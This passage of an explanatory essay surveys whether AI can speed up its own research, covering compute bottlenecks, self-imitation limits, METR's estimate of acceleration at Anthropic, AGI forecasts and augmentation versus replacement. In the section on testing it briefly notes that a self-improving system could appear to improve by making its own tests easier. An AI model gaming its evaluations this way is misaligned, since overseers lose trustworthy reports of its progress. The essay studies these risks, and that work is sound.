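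In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, Loosemore (2011) made a similar reply, suggesting that a clever enough experimenter might replace a slow experiment with quick "micro-experiments". Loosemore also argued that laboratories are short of scientists, so it would be a strange coincidence if they had reached the limits of experimental speed as well. But a laboratory that spends its money sensibly will divide it so that an extra dollar yields roughly as much progress whether it goes to staff or equipment, so it would be no coincidence for the laboratory to be short of both.

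A shortage of compute could also hold back the use of new algorithms. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithmic progress has been faster for large training runs, at about 2.5-fold a year, than for small ones, at 1.5-fold. In an extreme case, AI could discover excellent algorithms that bring no benefit until training runs grow larger than anyone has the compute for. Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because compute kept growing. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have a reason to look for algorithms that work well on a small scale.

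### Research that speeds up only in part

AI will probably help with some parts of research much more than others, which could produce a growth spurt that soon ends. Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each using half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. The other process is a bottleneck of the kind Thorstad described, and overall efficiency can at most double until somebody improves that process too.

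Some parts also have little room to improve. If code already uses a chip at half of its maximum efficiency, better code can at most double the speed. Other algorithms have improved by factors of thousands and may still improve a great deal.

An experiment by METR, a research group that measures the abilities of AI systems, shows gains running out in this way. Its AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress had roughly stopped once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Human contributors estimated that their own work cost about $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain in speed, and their returns diminished much more slowly. The agents' results come from a single run on one heavily studied problem, and better agents may get further before their progress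 stops.

### Why copying itself doesn't improve a model

In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) explain why a language model cannot train a better successor on its own output if imitation is the only goal, however much text it writes.

Let Q be the probabilities that the current model gives to different texts, and R the probabilities that its successor gives them. Training penalises the successor for giving a low probability to the texts it sees. If those texts come from Q, the average penalty is:

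H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

H(Q) depends only on the current model, Q, so the successor, R, can't change it. D(Q‖R) measures how far R is from Q. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are the same. The best possible successor is therefore an exact copy. If the current model answers a question wrongly 30 per cent of the time, that copy will too.

In practice, a successor learns from a limited number of its predecessor's outputs and can turn out worse than its predecessor. In the simplest model of this process, each generation copies the frequencies in a sample of N outputs from the last one and loses on average 1/N of the remaining diversity. With samples of 100 outputs, about 37 per cent of the original diversity is left after 100 generations.

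The error shrinks if some of the training data comes from an accurate outside source. If a tenth of each generation's data does, about 12 per cent of the original error remains after 20 generations. The error still eventually disappears if the outside share falls slowly towards zero, as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. But if the share falls faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of the error remains for ever.

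Zenil and colleagues conclude that a self-improving system needs some test that doesn't rely only on its own judgment. People don't have to provide that test. A chess program can improve by playing only against itself, because the rules determine who won. A model can write faster code if a computer times it, or find new proofs if a proof checker rejects the invalid ones. The paper's subtitle says the singularity is not near without "symbolic model synthesis", which the text defines as building explicit programs, equations or theories and testing them. An ordinary neural network that did this reliably would qualify.

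AI research has tests of this kind. A laboratory can measure whether a new training method reaches a given score with less compute. The mathematics therefore rules out a closed loop of imitation, which few laboratories would choose, but not the loop in Cunningham and colleagues' model.

Testing is a more serious difficulty. A system that keeps widening its abilities also needs better tests, and it could appear to improve by making the tests easier. Current models judge their own work poorly. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reports that models that revise their own answers usually stop improving after a few rounds, and that without outside feedback they often fail to correct their mistakes or even do worse. Systems that rewrite their own code still depend on outside benchmarks.

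### What AI can't practise in a data centre

Many skills cannot be checked automatically the way a mathematical proof can. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that AI would not quickly become superintelligent in most fields even if it fully automated AI research. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. Reed expects an isolated AI to keep improving on its benchmarks without getting much better at the real tasks they are meant to measure.

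Reed thinks AI systems become good at what they can practise. A model can learn programming from the vast number of working programs that programmers have written. For most other jobs, the available text only describes the work or gives advice about it, which Reed compares to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. To get the missing data, AI companies would have to put their systems to work throughout the economy or rebuild parts of it themselves, and both take years.

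Reed considers three ways around this. First, AI might learn from far less data, but that wouldn't help if the relevant data don't exist. Second, it might practise in simulations, but somebody would have to know what success looks like. Even in software, where success is relatively easy to test, he reports that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on the coding benchmark SWE-bench. A simulation of a market would have to include what millions of people want, which nobody knows until they choose. Third, AI might invent a way of learning so quickly on the job that it needed little practice beforehand. Reed doubts that researchers in a data centre could tell which learning method was best without a wide range of real problems to test them on.

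Reed's argument is most convincing for work whose success depends on other people's reactions, such as selling a new product or winning an election. It is less convincing about fast learning. People also start jobs for which they have no records, and they manage by using what they learned elsewhere. A laboratory could test fast learning by withholding an entire programming language, an unfamiliar game or a branch of chemistry, then measuring how quickly a new method learns it, though the result might not predict how well the method would learn to negotiate. Reed admits that his claim about the missing data is partly a guess.

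Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar possibility in economic terms. They distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI find better algorithms, from broad capabilities, which matter to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow capabilities have to feed back into AI research, so they could accelerate while the broad ones improved at an ordinary pace. Mathematics and other programming work that computers can check would perhaps accelerate too.

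Their condition for broad capabilities has an extra term for this. Suppose the total elasticity for algorithms is 1.2, which is enough for self-sustaining acceleration, but each 1 per cent rise in A reduces the elasticity of broad capability with respect to A by 0.3 per cent. The sum for broad capabilities is then 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, so they don't accelerate. Narrow acceleration would not by itself produce superintelligence. But an AI working only on benchmarks might discover a method that learns from very few examples, which could quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress.

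### Revenue that pays for more compute

It is unrealistic to assume that compute stays fixed, though the assumption is useful for testing what software can do alone. More capable AI earns more money, which buys more chips for training, experiments and running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues include these loops in their condition, so a research loop too weak to sustain acceleration alone could still do so with the chips this money buys.

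By their figures, at 9 per cent a point, the research loop has about 0.6 of the strength it needs. If the extra money went only into training compute, each index point would have to raise that spending by roughly 6 or 7 per cent to make up the rest, or by about 11 per cent if AI had only doubled the engineers' productivity. Nobody has a good estimate of the actual effect on spending. The revenue of AI companies has grown about threefold a year, but some of that growth comes from customers getting used to AI, and investors still provide most of the money that laboratories spend.

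Loosemore expected governments and companies to invest heavily once AI approached the human level, and thought that scarce hardware would slow only the first stages of an explosion. The prediction about investment has held up well, as the growth in the stock of chips shows. But chips need factories and electricity, and local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026. Spending also can't outgrow the economy for long. A budget that started at 1 per cent of world output and tripled every year would exceed all of today's output in a little over four years. After that, spending could keep growing at that rate only if AI made the economy grow much faster.

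### Which limits are permanent

Whitfill and Wu's second estimate implies a permanent ceiling on AI progress only if the amount of compute stays fixed. If companies keep adding chips, progress can continue, but it can't get far ahead of the supply of compute. Reed's limit would also delay superintelligence rather than prevent it, since he thinks AI will get there by working in one industry after another. Opposition to data centres could last for years or end with a change of policy.

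Some limits would remain whatever AI did. Code can't exceed the maximum speed of its chip, and a model that only imitates itself can't get better, although laboratories can avoid the second limit by testing their models against something else. Developing a new system also takes time. In Burtsev's model, if research becomes very fast but the development cycle stays the same length, a gain can multiply by at most R in each cycle. With an R of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, the maximum is 2.25-fold a year. More compute or more researchers can raise this maximum only by shortening the cycle or increasing R.

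Nobody knows whether good ideas about AI will run out permanently. Burtsev shows that R can rise above 1 for a while, then fall back below it as researchers exhaust a particular approach to AI. A new approach could then raise R again.

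## What has been measured by 2026, and how long forecasters expect to wait

If AI is speeding up its own development, the effect should appear first inside the laboratories that build it. Until recently, outsiders learned about this mostly from the laboratories' own announcements. In November 2026 METR published an estimate based on Anthropic's internal data, and several forecasters moved their dates forward because of it.

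### How much of the research AI does

In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The share was in the low single digits before the company released its coding agent in February 2025. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain, because counting lines of code doesn't measure their quality. Somebody still has to decide which experiments the code should run.

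Anthropic's R&D Automation Index covers research more broadly. It uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

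Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that no standard method exists for such measurements and that having AI evaluate AI's work is risky. Two readings are also a weak basis for forecasting. A straight line through them reaches 100 per cent in early 2028, but an S-shaped curve through the same points passes 90 per cent by February 2027. The index also measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. A laboratory could hand a quarter of its tasks to AI and move no faster if the remaining tasks limited its overall speed.

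### Where the agents still need people

AI does best on research tasks that come with a clear score. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

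In a more open-ended experiment, Claude agents investigated how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Results were scored by how much they closed the gap between the weak model's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

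Judgement about what to try next is harder to score. Anthropic took 129 moments from real sessions when a researcher had taken a detour, and asked various models what they would have done instead. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, compared their answers with the researcher's choice. It preferred Opus 4.5's answer in 51 per cent of the comparisons and Mythos Preview's in 64 per cent. Anthropic picked moments where the researcher had chosen badly, so the results are evidence that the models are improving, but not that they choose better than researchers in general.

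Independent evidence is scarcer and less favorable. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases is a small sample, and authors may prefer their own approach. Still, the outcome fits Anthropic's own account that large gaps remain when Claude has to choose goals.

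OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam points to less impressive figures that OpenAI published with the claim. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the company's models succeeded without human intervention only 86 per cent of the time. They succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, and results for July were no better than those for the first seven months of the year as a whole.

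The two claims are compatible because an intern can ask for help. A system that needs occasional correction may save a researcher days of work, but it can't yet run a long chain of tasks alone. If each step succeeds 86 per cent of the time and nobody corrects the failures, a project of 20 such steps succeeds about 5 per cent of the time.

### METR's estimate of the pace at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on benchmark scores, compute, headcount and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

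The main measurement comes from AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), but the result depends on the method of analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that alternative choices give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gives 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the 1.4 figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its rivals may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

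METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast. METR calls this figure very uncertain, and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

Anthropic's employees gave much higher numbers in informal polls. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that they said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had said a few months earlier about another model, Claude Mythos 5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought and one person's productivity gain is not the same as the company's.

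METR had good reason to be wary of such reports, because in a trial it ran in 2025, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI tools yet afterwards believed the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. The tools are now far better, but the trial showed how badly people can judge their own speed. Comparing the same researchers' work with and without AI would settle much of the uncertainty, and The Decoder reports that METR considers such an experiment hard to organise but extremely informative.

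Even a real gain in researchers' productivity speeds up a laboratory's progress by a smaller factor, because research also needs compute. In spring 2026, when Anthropic's researchers were reporting a fourfold gain, Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, preferred an outside estimate of 1.6-fold. He calculated that this would make overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. Anthropic thought that a real fourfold gain would less than double the pace.

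The company's published estimates have risen since then. In its public risk report in August, it described a considerable speed-up, but to less than double the pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical document released with the model in September, the company reported no sustained doubling. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives that card's estimate as at least 1.5. The company put the figure at 1.7 in the card for a later model, Haiku 5.5. METR's estimate is higher partly because it includes models that Anthropic has not released.

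METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research in July. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

Outsiders cannot check most of this because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that revealing what drives the speed-up could give other developers a roadmap, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gives it a reason to make its progress look fast. METR took no payment for the work but received free use of Claude. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating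 AI development amid slowdown calls*, mention some disagreement within METR's team.

If the estimate is right, AI is already making a real difference to AI research, but that doesn't mean the acceleration would sustain itself. Training compute kept growing throughout the period, even if no faster than before, and handing many tasks to AI within a year could have caused a single jump in pace. To tell a self-sustaining loop from a jump, researchers would need to see the pace rise again after the first wave of automation. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the assessment and isn't confident in that conclusion.

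### Time horizons and the public index

METR also publishes the best-known measure of how AI systems improve. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time. This horizon was about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude 3.7 Sonnet a year later and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that.

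At first, the time horizon doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. In January 2026 METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the update, explains that the new data confirmed a faster trend since 2024, which METR had previously based on only six models. Anthropic now puts the doubling time at roughly four months, or about eightfold growth a year.

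The longest horizon estimates are the least reliable. To find the 50 per cent point, METR needs tasks that a model fails about half the time, but the best models now complete nearly everything in the set, so a few lucky or unlucky results can move the estimate by many hours. For Claude Opus 4.5, the central estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, but the range extended beyond 20 hours, which METR attributed to noise, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. METR could say only that Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, and it considers longer estimates unreliable with its current tasks. Stanford HAI (2026) reports that, more generally, models master tests within months that their designers meant to last for years.

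A 50 per cent success rate is also too low for most work. At 80 per cent, the horizon of Opus 4.5 was only 27 minutes.

The Epoch Capabilities Index is less affected when models master one of its tests. According to Epoch AI, the best score rose from 150 for OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The trend since September 2024 is about 14 points a year, with no sign of further acceleration. Naam cites Epoch's rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon. At 14 points a year, the time horizon would double every 4.3 months, which is close to what Anthropic reports. Linear growth in the index and exponential growth in time horizons therefore describe much the same trend.

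One reason the public index can rise steadily while Anthropic's doubles its pace is that the public index follows the best released model from any company. A laboratory that is catching up with its rivals improves faster by its own record without moving the frontier any faster, and Todd suspected in spring 2026 that Anthropic was doing this. Another reason is that METR saw models that nobody outside the company can use. Mowshowitz points out that the released models alone are consistent with progress having jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. If the unreleased models are as good as their scores suggest, the public index should start to rise faster when they or their equivalents come out.

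### Naam's case against an explosion soon

Naam no longer relies on his 2014 analogy with simulating molecules. He accepts that AI is helping to improve AI and expects it to do so autonomously at some point. But he estimates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong as it is now to sustain itself, a much larger shortfall than in Cunningham and colleagues' central calibration.

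Part of his argument is that benchmarks overstate what AI can do. By Epoch's rule of thumb, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol should succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about four hours. *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid takeoff that forecasters published in 2025, projected about 11 hours by July 2026. The figure from OpenAI's own research tasks was 15 minutes, about 1/16 of the benchmark-based estimate and 1/44 of the scenario's projection.

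Naam admits that the figures are not directly comparable. OpenAI's tasks come from real projects, with missing context and vague aims, and its count excludes any success that needed a person's help. The 15-minute figure is probably the better guide for claims about fully autonomous research, but it is a poor guide to how much AI speeds up people who are willing to step in, as Anthropic's researchers mostly do.

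In the Noahpinion post *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economics blogger Noah Smith summarises the rest of the case, which is that returns diminish. Each gain in capability produces a smaller speed-up and takes exponentially more compute and money. Smith also cites the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who accept that progress has accelerated but find that each unit of progress has cost more than the last. They estimate that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

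Naam also argued that there was no sign yet of an acceleration. METR's report, published two months after his essay, is the strongest evidence against that claim, but it doesn't refute his estimate of the loop's strength, because the pace could double once even if the loop is still too weak to run by itself.

### When forecasters expect it

Forecasts of "AGI" differ by decades partly because they are about different things. The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, forecasts when AI will be able to fully automate AI research, and it updated its forecast after METR's report. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) disagrees with the Project. He puts the chance of reaching that point in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent, which implies that the Project puts it at 50 per cent or more. He would be surprised if nothing close to such a system existed by the end of 2028.

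Others expect something similar slightly later. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though this is a target, not a forecast. In a paper from late September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark and others tentatively extrapolate that by mid-2028 AI could automate research projects that take months. In spring 2026 Todd expected something like AGI and an intelligence explosion within three or four years if existing trends continued, and within one or two if they accelerated.

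On Metaculus, a website where volunteers make forecasts, the expected date for general AI depends on which tests a system must pass. For "weakly general" AI, one system must pass a form of the Turing test, do well on two written exams and learn an old video game. The question about the "first general AI system" adds a harder Turing test and a robot that can assemble a model car. In July 2026 the two forecasts were about four years apart.

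The Forecasting Research Institute set a broader standard in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). To count as AGI, a system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert on the panel gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists would agree such a system existed before 2100. If it arrives by then, the median date is 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests. Together, the experts' answers imply only about a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050.

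The research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, and Grace, Stewart and colleagues report the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

| Forecaster and date | What has to exist | Median or stated odds | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that fully automates AI research | 50 per cent or more in 2027, as Mowshowitz implies | no deliberate slowdown |
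| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | the same | somewhat under 50 per cent in 2027 | no deliberate slowdown |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "weakly general" AI | August 2028 | none |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "first general AI system" | October 2032 | none |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI better than top professionals at all mainly non-physical work | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) | it arrives before 2100 |
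| AI Impacts, 2023 | machines better and cheaper than people at every task | 2047 | science continues undisrupted |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | machines that could do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 | science continues undisrupted |

The last two rows are a reason to be cautious about surveys. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, yet asking about occupations instead of tasks changed the forecast by 69 years. The forecast for tasks was also 13 years sooner than in a survey taken a year before.

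The forecasts of the AI Futures Project and the Forecasting Research Institute could both be right only if progress in AI research spread very slowly to other work. AI would have to automate its own research in 2027 and still not outperform people at most office work until 2050. Reed's argument about missing data for most jobs would explain a delay of some years, but over two decades, AI that kept improving itself would have plenty of time to overcome that lack of data. The Institute's experts therefore probably doubt that AI research will be automated so soon, or that automating it would set off an intelligence explosion. The Institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

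The shortest forecasts also have a weakness, because many people changed their forecasts after reading a report whose best evidence they could not see. Mowshowitz thinks some are now overreacting and most should have changed their forecasts months earlier, in response to what the laboratories were already saying. Even close observers have been wrong by a wide margin. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

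Older predictions have a mixed record. Good predicted that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century, but none was. In 1993 Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. In 2023 the best AI systems could write a decent essay but could complete only a few minutes' worth of programming on their own. His wider range, from 2005 to 2030, has not ended yet, and the AI Futures Project's forecast falls within it. In 2016 Walsh predicted a wait of thirty or forty years, which would end between 2046 and 2056, much closer to the surveys' estimates. If superhuman machines arrived then, that alone would not refute his doubts about runaway growth.

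### What the wait is for

When forecasters disagree about the next few years, they mostly disagree about the supply of compute and whether current methods can produce good research judgement. The delay they expect has little to do with intractable problems, such as finding a fast way to solve the travelling salesman problem exactly.

Compute was getting scarcer in early 2026. Todd reports that its price, which had historically fallen by about 30 per cent a year, rose by 30 per cent in four months. This may have happened because AI systems were becoming more useful faster than factories could make chips to run them, or because demand for coding agents surged briefly. Anthropic lists chip production, electricity grids and the links between chips among the factors that could stall progress, though it considers a stall unlikely.

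New ideas are harder to forecast. Naam doubts that a runaway loop can start without a major conceptual breakthrough, since current models need far more training data than people do and have trouble learning reliably from experience. Anthropic concedes that today's methods may never produce good judgement about which problems matter. But it argues that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind current language models, are years apart. On that view, AI could speed up research a great deal while people still supplied the few big ideas. People would remain a bottleneck, because AI could not keep improving itself without them.

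The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Smith quotes, expects AI to acquire judgement suddenly, as it did in mathematics. In 2023 a model couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and by autumn 2026 one had reportedly solved a famous open problem in 88 hours. He thinks AI research also offers many easy gains to a system that is persistent enough. The comparison works well for improvements that a laboratory can test with little time and compute. It is weaker for ideas whose value appears only in a full-size training run, because checking a failed proof takes a few seconds and a failed run may take months.

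The later dates in the table depend more on machines doing physical work. The harder Metaculus question can't resolve until a robot can assemble a model car, and machines that can do every occupation would have to do the work of plumbers and surgeons. AI wouldn't need these physical skills to automate AI research.

Human decisions could outweigh all of these. Mowshowitz says that the short timelines would lengthen if laboratories or governments chose to slow down, and some laboratories have already paused parts of their training. The preferred plan in *AI 2040*, a follow-up to *AI 2027*, is a deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence until 2040. *FP! Week In Review #41*, from the newsletter fasterplease, describes the economics of that scenario as absurd, particularly the assumption that output would grow by 50 per cent in 2032 and then double every year on average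 until 2037. The author does not raise the same objection to the technology, and thinks superintelligence could come sooner rather than later.

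## What it means to augment people or to replace them

What would happen to people is a separate question from when superhuman machines will arrive. Some writers warn that machines will replace us and others say machines will extend our abilities, but they often mean different things by "replace".

### Four things a machine can take over

A machine replaces people at a task when it does what a person used to do, as calculators do with long division. It replaces them in a livelihood when nobody will pay a person for the work any more. Machines could also take over collective decisions, such as what a company invests in or whether a country goes to war. They could also replace humanity altogether, if humans died out and machines remained.

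A technology can augment people at one of these levels while it replaces them at another. Calculators took over arithmetic from engineers, who could then attempt designs that would have taken too long to work out by hand. Losing one role also doesn't always mean losing the next. People without paid work could still vote and hold office, at least in principle.

A surgeon who operates through a robot moves controls at a console, and the robot's instruments copy the movements on a smaller scale, without the tremor of a human hand. The robot augments the surgeon, who still decides on every cut and can do more delicate work than before. But it may replace some of the surgeon's colleagues. Suppose a hospital performs 12 operations a day, and the robot lets each surgeon do four instead of three. The hospital then needs three surgeons instead of four, unless more patients come.

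A manager who approves every machine recommendation without reading it is in almost the opposite position. The manager keeps the job, the salary and the legal responsibility, but the machine makes the decisions, including ones the manager would have rejected after reading the recommendation. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider suggested the name "humanly extended machines" for automated systems in which people mainly do what engineers could not automate. Providing a legally required human signature would be one such job.

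A manager can direct a machine without reading all its recommendations, by setting its goals, checking a random sample of what it recommends and overruling it when the recommendations look bad. But if most managers, ministers and judges stopped checking, machines would be making society's collective decisions, even though nobody had lost a job and no law had changed.

Now suppose doctors swap a person's neurons one by one for artificial ones that work in exactly the same way. The person keeps the same skills, job and vote, so machines have not taken over any task, livelihood or decision. The swap also adds no abilities, unless the new parts can later run faster. But no biological brain is left at the end. If everyone had this operation, the biological species would die out, and whether people died out with it would depend on whether each patient survived.

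### Augmentation as an aim

In the spring and summer of 1957, Licklider recorded what he did during his working hours. He spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting ready to think, by finding information, calculating or plotting graphs. He once needed several hours to put the results of six experiments into comparable form, and then a few seconds to see what he wanted to know.

Licklider proposed a partnership in which people would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers did the routine work in between. A machine that did all his preparation instantly would have given him nearly seven times as much time for thinking. To speed him up further, it would have had to do some of the thinking. This estimate is based on his work alone, and he hoped he wasn't typical. He also noticed that he often chose problems because the clerical work was manageable,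 so better tools might have led him to better problems.

Licklider did not expect the partnership to last. He wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years", and he conceded that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would do little militarily important thinking alone before 1980. Licklider reckoned that this left about five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, though the 15 might be 10 or 500. One of the founding papers on augmentation therefore treats it as a stage on the way to replacement, at least in intellectual work.

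Douglas Engelbart's *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962) defines augmentation as increasing a person's ability to approach a complex problem, understand it and solve it. His example is an architect who designs a building on a screen with the help of a computer "clerk". The architect chooses the layout, and the clerk draws the excavation and works out that one window will reflect sunlight onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The architect can do more than before, but the computer has taken the place of a human clerk.

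In *Two computer scientists, two visions*, the technology journalist John Markoff (2024) contrasts Engelbart's project with the laboratory that John McCarthy was setting up on the other side of Stanford University. McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", wanted to build a machine with all of a person's abilities. Markoff notes that Engelbart's vision also pointed to a world that needs fewer people.

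Engelbart thought that intelligence was unlikely to be what limited people's intellectual work, and that they could get much more out of the same brains with better tools, language, methods and training. He recommended making the quickest gains first, starting with tools for computer programmers, and using those gains to make more. People are part of this self-improving loop, but unlike Good's machines, they don't get new brains. Whether progress speeds up again depends on how fast the problems get harder.

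Vinge argued that augmentation, which he called intelligence amplification, could itself lead to the singularity. He included ordinary networks and interfaces as well as direct links to the brain. In 1993, he thought a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test. He expected amplification to be much easier than AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems of building a mind and engineers would only have to add to it. His suggestions ranged from chess tournaments for teams of people and computers to experiments that would give an animal's developing brain access to simulated neural structures. So far AI has advanced faster, since computers have improved far more than the people who use them.

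If Vinge is right, choosing augmentation doesn't avoid a singularity. He had hoped it would at least be a safer way to reach one, but gave up on that. One of his reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Humans also evolved through deadly competition, so a mind that engineers built from scratch might be kinder than an amplified human. For everyone outside the elite, the result could be much like losing control to machines.

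### Four places for people

Chalmers describes four possibilities for people in a world with AI far more intelligent than they are: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. Isolation means having little or nothing to do with the machines, perhaps because they or we live in a virtual world. He thinks many people would dislike this because it would cut them off from progress elsewhere. Inferiority means sharing a world with the machines as lesser beings. Chalmers doubts this would work when the machines are so much faster, and he fears it would greatly reduce the significance of our lives. He prefers integration, in which people become superintelligent themselves.

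He may be too quick to reject inferiority. A comfortable life among friends and children doesn't obviously become pointless because someone else is cleverer. But people living that way would depend on the goodwill of beings they couldn't control, which is probably a better reason to want something else.

Chalmers thinks that people who integrate with machines would probably have to give up their biological brains entirely to match the machines' speed and capacity. They could replace the brain bit by bit, or scan it and run a copy, if anyone could build the technology. The outcome that augments people most would therefore replace the whole brain, and it would be worth having only if they survived the process.

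### Whether a gradually uploaded person survives

Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, divides this into two questions: whether the upload would be conscious, and whether it would be the same person.

To consider whether consciousness would survive, Chalmers returns to the patient whose neurons doctors replace one at a time. If each new part responds to every signal exactly as the old neuron did, the patient behaves normally and keeps claiming to be conscious. Consciousness must then vanish suddenly, fade away or remain. If it vanished suddenly, replacing one neuron or even part of a neuron would end a full mental life, which seems extremely unlikely. If it faded, the patient might at some stage see only in black and white, yet describe a colourful sunset and notice nothing wrong. Chalmers finds this implausible too, so he concludes that consciousness most likely remains.

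The argument depends on how hard it is to believe that someone's experience could fade without their noticing. Some people with brain damage insist that they can see when they are blind, so people can be badly wrong about their own experience. But their brains are damaged, whereas a partly uploaded brain would be working normally. A philosopher who thinks that only living tissue can be conscious could still accept that the experience of the person being uploaded fades unnoticed. Asking that person would not settle the matter, because they would give the same answer whether or not their experience had faded.

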